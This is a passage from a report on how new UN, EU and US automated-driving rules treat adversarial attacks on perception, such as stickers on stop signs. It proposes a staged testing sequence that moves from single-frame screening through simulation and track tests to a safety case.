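In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and that their test environments are credible, and monitor vehicles after deployment. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

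UN Regulation 185, one of the two texts that make up the rules, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement. It cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

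The other text, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national rules, and any country that cannot do so must explain why in writing.

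Neither text appears to require an adversarial perception test. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation sets no single performance threshold. An authority could still ask how a manufacturer has dealt with adversarial signs. Most people can read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that can't arguably falls short of the competent human driver in that situation.

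The details are still changing. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provisions for assessing them. The second phase of the work covers end-to-end driving models, among other subjects, and is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through a management system that covers data, training, testing and monitoring, partly to avoid needing product-specific AI tests. If regulators choose that approach, a mandatory patch test becomes less likely.

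Reporting rules may also not cover attacks that alter the scene in front of the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which manufacturers would report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (one of the car's computers). Putting a sticker on a road sign doesn't involve breaking into a computer, so manufacturers could reasonably disagree on whether to report it as a cybersecurity incident.

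The EU can include UN regulations in its own approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU law (European Commission, 2025). Its own rules for automated driving systems cover fully automated vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated parking in predefined facilities (EUR-Lex). These rules do not appear to contain a dedicated adversarial test either. The EU's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must address, but this requirement does not apply directly to cars that need EU type approval. The Act requires the Commission to take such requirements into account in future vehicle rules.

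The United States has no binding federal standard for how well an automated driving system must perform. NHTSA asked for comments on a possible framework in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head said the agency planned to define "behavioral competencies" with objective tests and finish the rules before the end of President Trump's term. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. The guidance's 15 possible chapters include safety cases and validation, but none is devoted to attacks or cybersecurity.

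Congress has considered a similar approach. Smart Cities Dive describes a draft House bill that would require manufacturers to submit a safety case to NHTSA but let them certify it themselves. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026), and in June Holland & Knight (2026) still described it as the leading bill on autonomous vehicles.

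### A useful screen or a misleading one?

The case for testing single frames is that it is fast and covers many situations. A computer can attack thousands of recorded frames in the time it takes to prepare one track test, and road driving would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to reveal some of the same failures. Perception models also change with every software update, and testers can use a fixed set of difficult frames to check quickly whether an update has made the model worse. Supporters can also argue that average performance in normal traffic is the wrong measure of security, because an attacker chooses the rare case.

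The opposing view is that single-frame results are misleading without tests of the rest of the vehicle. They can exaggerate the danger, since trackers, other sensors and early braking compensate for many errors. They can also understate it, because a detector that resists one patch may fail against a better one. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing and a bias towards short evaluations among the main gaps in this research. Improving single-frame robustness scores could also make the car less safe on an ordinary day, since some segmentation models became more robust only by losing half their accuracy on clean images.

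Much of this disagreement depends on how testers use the screen. A screen can let through many harmless failures, because later tests can reject them, but it must not discard dangerous ones, and screening by per-frame success can do that. In the simulated stop-sign study, a cut-off at success in 65% of frames would have kept an attack that caused no violations and discarded one that caused a violation in every run at 35 mph. Testers would do much better to sort failures by their effect on the planner and by whether they occur before the car has to brake.

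### A sequence of tests

A reasonable assessment would begin with single frames and add the rest of the vehicle in stages. Testers would first look for failures in both altered frames and ordinary scenes, since natural failures need no attacker and their frequency can be measured. They would run several kinds of attack, check that the search has converged, and compare each computed pattern with a random or blank one of the same size. They would then rank the failures by how much they change the vehicle's driving plan.

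Next, they test the highest-ranked failures on sequences of frames with the vehicle's own tracker and sensor fusion. The sequences should come from continuous recordings or renderings, which preserve the correlation between neighbouring frames.

Testers then run the failures that remain after screening in closed-loop simulation, and repeat the same runs without the attack. Screening makes this practical, because at 30 one-minute runs each, 10,000 candidates would take 5,000 hours of simulated driving, while the 100 most serious would take 50. Thirty runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 10%, so a claim that an attack works less than 1% of the time needs about 300 runs without a failure. The testers should vary speed, lighting and starting position between runs, because 300 identical runs provide no more evidence than one.

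Testers then try a small sample of the failures on the complete vehicle at a closed track. The sample should include some that testers screened out as harmless in the earlier stages, to check whether the screening wrongly discarded any. If one of these makes the car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should, the testers need to correct the screening and repeat the earlier stages.

Finally, the manufacturer estimates how often each remaining failure will occur and how feasible the attack is, and includes both estimates in the safety case with the measured consequences. The estimates should be ranges, because the frequency of attacks is largely a guess. Monitoring after deployment can narrow the ranges if the car records enough sensor data to show that there was a sign the software missed.
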